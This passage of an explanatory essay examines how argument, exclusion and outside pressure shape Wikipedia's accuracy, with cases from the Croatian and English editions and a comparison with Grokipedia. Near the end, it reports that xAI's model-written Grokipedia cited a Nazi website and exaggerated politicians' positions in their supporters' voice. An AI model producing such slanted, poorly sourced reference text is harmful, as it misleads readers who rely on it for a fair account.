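This can be consistent with the finding that disagreement helps. Shi and colleagues studied groups of people who were willing to argue within Wikipedia's rules, even if they disagreed about politics. Editors who accept peer-reviewed studies as evidence can use them to correct each other, but an editor who rejects such studies can't be corrected that way. Wikipedia's better articles may therefore result partly from argument and partly from excluding some of the people who wanted to argue.

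### When the wrong side wins

Excluding opponents works equally well for whichever side gets ahead first. The Croatian edition of Wikipedia has the same core rules as the English one, but a small group of nationalist administrators controlled it for about a decade and blocked editors who opposed them. A 2021 assessment for the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, found that the Croatian articles played down the crimes of the Ustaše, the fascists who ruled Croatia during the Second World War.

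The Serbian edition, written in a closely related language, fared better. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023), which compares the Serbo-Croatian editions, describes political disagreement among the Serbian edition's editors as a strength and connects this with the findings of Shi and colleagues.

The English edition's much larger size doesn't fully protect it. Grabowski and Klein (2023) argue in *Wikipedia’s Intentional Distortion of the History of the Holocaust* that a small group of committed editors spent about ten years rewriting its articles on the Holocaust in Poland. The two historians say the articles exaggerated how much Poles had helped Jews, played down Polish antisemitism and blamed Jews for their own persecution. They examined 25 articles and nearly 300 talk pages and other behind-the-scenes pages, and interviewed editors. Other editors had tried to correct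 the articles, but Grabowski says in a University of Ottawa piece with the same title that the group made this practically impossible.

Some of the editors they criticised rejected the accusations and said the essay misrepresented their work. In a research review in Wikipedia's own newsletter (TeBlunthuis, Konieczny and Bayer, 2023), Nathan TeBlunthuis accepts the main finding and calls it an important contribution. The Arbitration Committee opened a case and banned a few editors from the subject. But the committee judges how editors behave, so it did not rule on the historians' main concern, which was whether the articles were true.

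A falsehood can also survive because hardly anyone contests it. For about 15 years, the English article on the Warsaw concentration camp said that the Nazis had gassed around 200,000 people there. The camp was real, but historians have found no good evidence that it had gas chambers. The claim had a published source, a book by a Polish judge, so it appeared to meet Wikipedia's rule on verifiability. Few English-speaking editors could have read the book, and fewer still would have known that historians rejected the claim.

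In each of these cases, the opponents of the false version were too few, knew too little or lacked the authority to remove it. The rules didn't prevent this, because people defending the false version could cite them too. This fits Greenstein and Zhu's finding that the most heavily revised articles came closest to neutral. An article on a little-known massacre may depend on three or four people, without the thousands of revisions that an article on a famous politician gets.

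### AI-written text and outside pressure

Wikipedia's editors now have to check text that takes almost no effort to produce. In 2024 Creston Brooks, Samuel Eggert and Denis Peskoff estimated that about 5% of new English articles contained substantial AI-written text, and that these articles tended to be lower quality. This fits Brandolini's law, because a person can generate an article in seconds, while an editor may need an hour to find out which of its references exist. In 2025 the English edition began to let administrators delete AI-written pages without the usual discussion if the text contained signs that nobody had reviewed it, such as a chatbot's reply to the user.

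Governments have also put pressure on the site, and authoritarian states have blocked all or part of it. In 2024 an Indian court ordered the Wikimedia Foundation to take down an article about a lawsuit against it, but India's Supreme Court overturned the order the next year. In April 2025 a US federal prosecutor wrote to the foundation questioning its tax exemption and accusing it of letting foreign interests spread propaganda. A few months later a committee of the House of Representatives began investigating organised manipulation of articles. Most editors are unpaid and use pseudonyms. If Steinsson is right that people leave when editing becomes unpleasant, threats that affect only one side could eventually change the content of the articles.

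Larry Sanger, who wrote the original neutrality rule, thinks that editors have distorted it. The first of his proposed reforms, in Encyclosphere's *Nine Theses*, is to end decisions by "consensus", which he calls an "institutional fiction" that hides disagreement. *Templates and sovereignty*, a study of five language editions, gives him some support. It concludes that a relatively small group of users wrote many of the most important rules and claimed that the community had agreed to them.

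Elon Musk launched a rival, Grokipedia, in October 2025. An AI model from his company xAI writes the articles, so no editors have to agree on them. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) found in *What did Elon change?* that Grokipedia began with 885,279 articles, many of them close copies of Wikipedia's. Its articles were longer on average and cited twice as many sources. They cited the Nazi website Stormfront 42 times, while English Wikipedia doesn't cite it at all. Those citations are a tiny share of the total, but they show what editors remove when they argue about sources.

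In *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, Koch and Posztos (2026) compared Wikipedia's and Grokipedia's biographies of American politicians. A program estimated how likely the author of each sentence was to support conservatives and how likely to support liberals. Grokipedia's biography was rated more conservative than Wikipedia's for 89% of Republicans but only 53% of Democrats.

The reason seems to be that Grokipedia exaggerates whatever position a politician holds. Koch and Posztos scored 1,022 current and former members of Congress by their voting records. Both encyclopedias sounded more conservative when they described more conservative politicians, but the effect was about twice as strong on Grokipedia. Its biographies of the most liberal politicians leaned further left than Wikipedia's, and those of the most conservative leaned further right. Koch and Posztos detected no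 extra help for Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent money. They suggest that the model may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters.

The researchers acknowledge that the program can't distinguish an author who takes sides from one who describes a politician's views. Wikipedia is also only a point of comparison and may itself be slanted. The two encyclopedias differ in much more than whether editors argue, so the comparison doesn't prove that argument made Wikipedia's biographies more even-handed.

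Competing encyclopedias may weaken one of the incentives that made arguments among Wikipedia's editors productive. In their 2017 draft, Shi and colleagues pointed out that Wikipedia had no serious competitor and only one article on each subject, so anyone who wanted to influence what the public read about climate change had to work with people who disagreed. Sanger proposes that Wikipedia allow competing articles on the same subject. Readers could then compare them, but each side could also write for its own supporters, as the rival newspapers do in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model.
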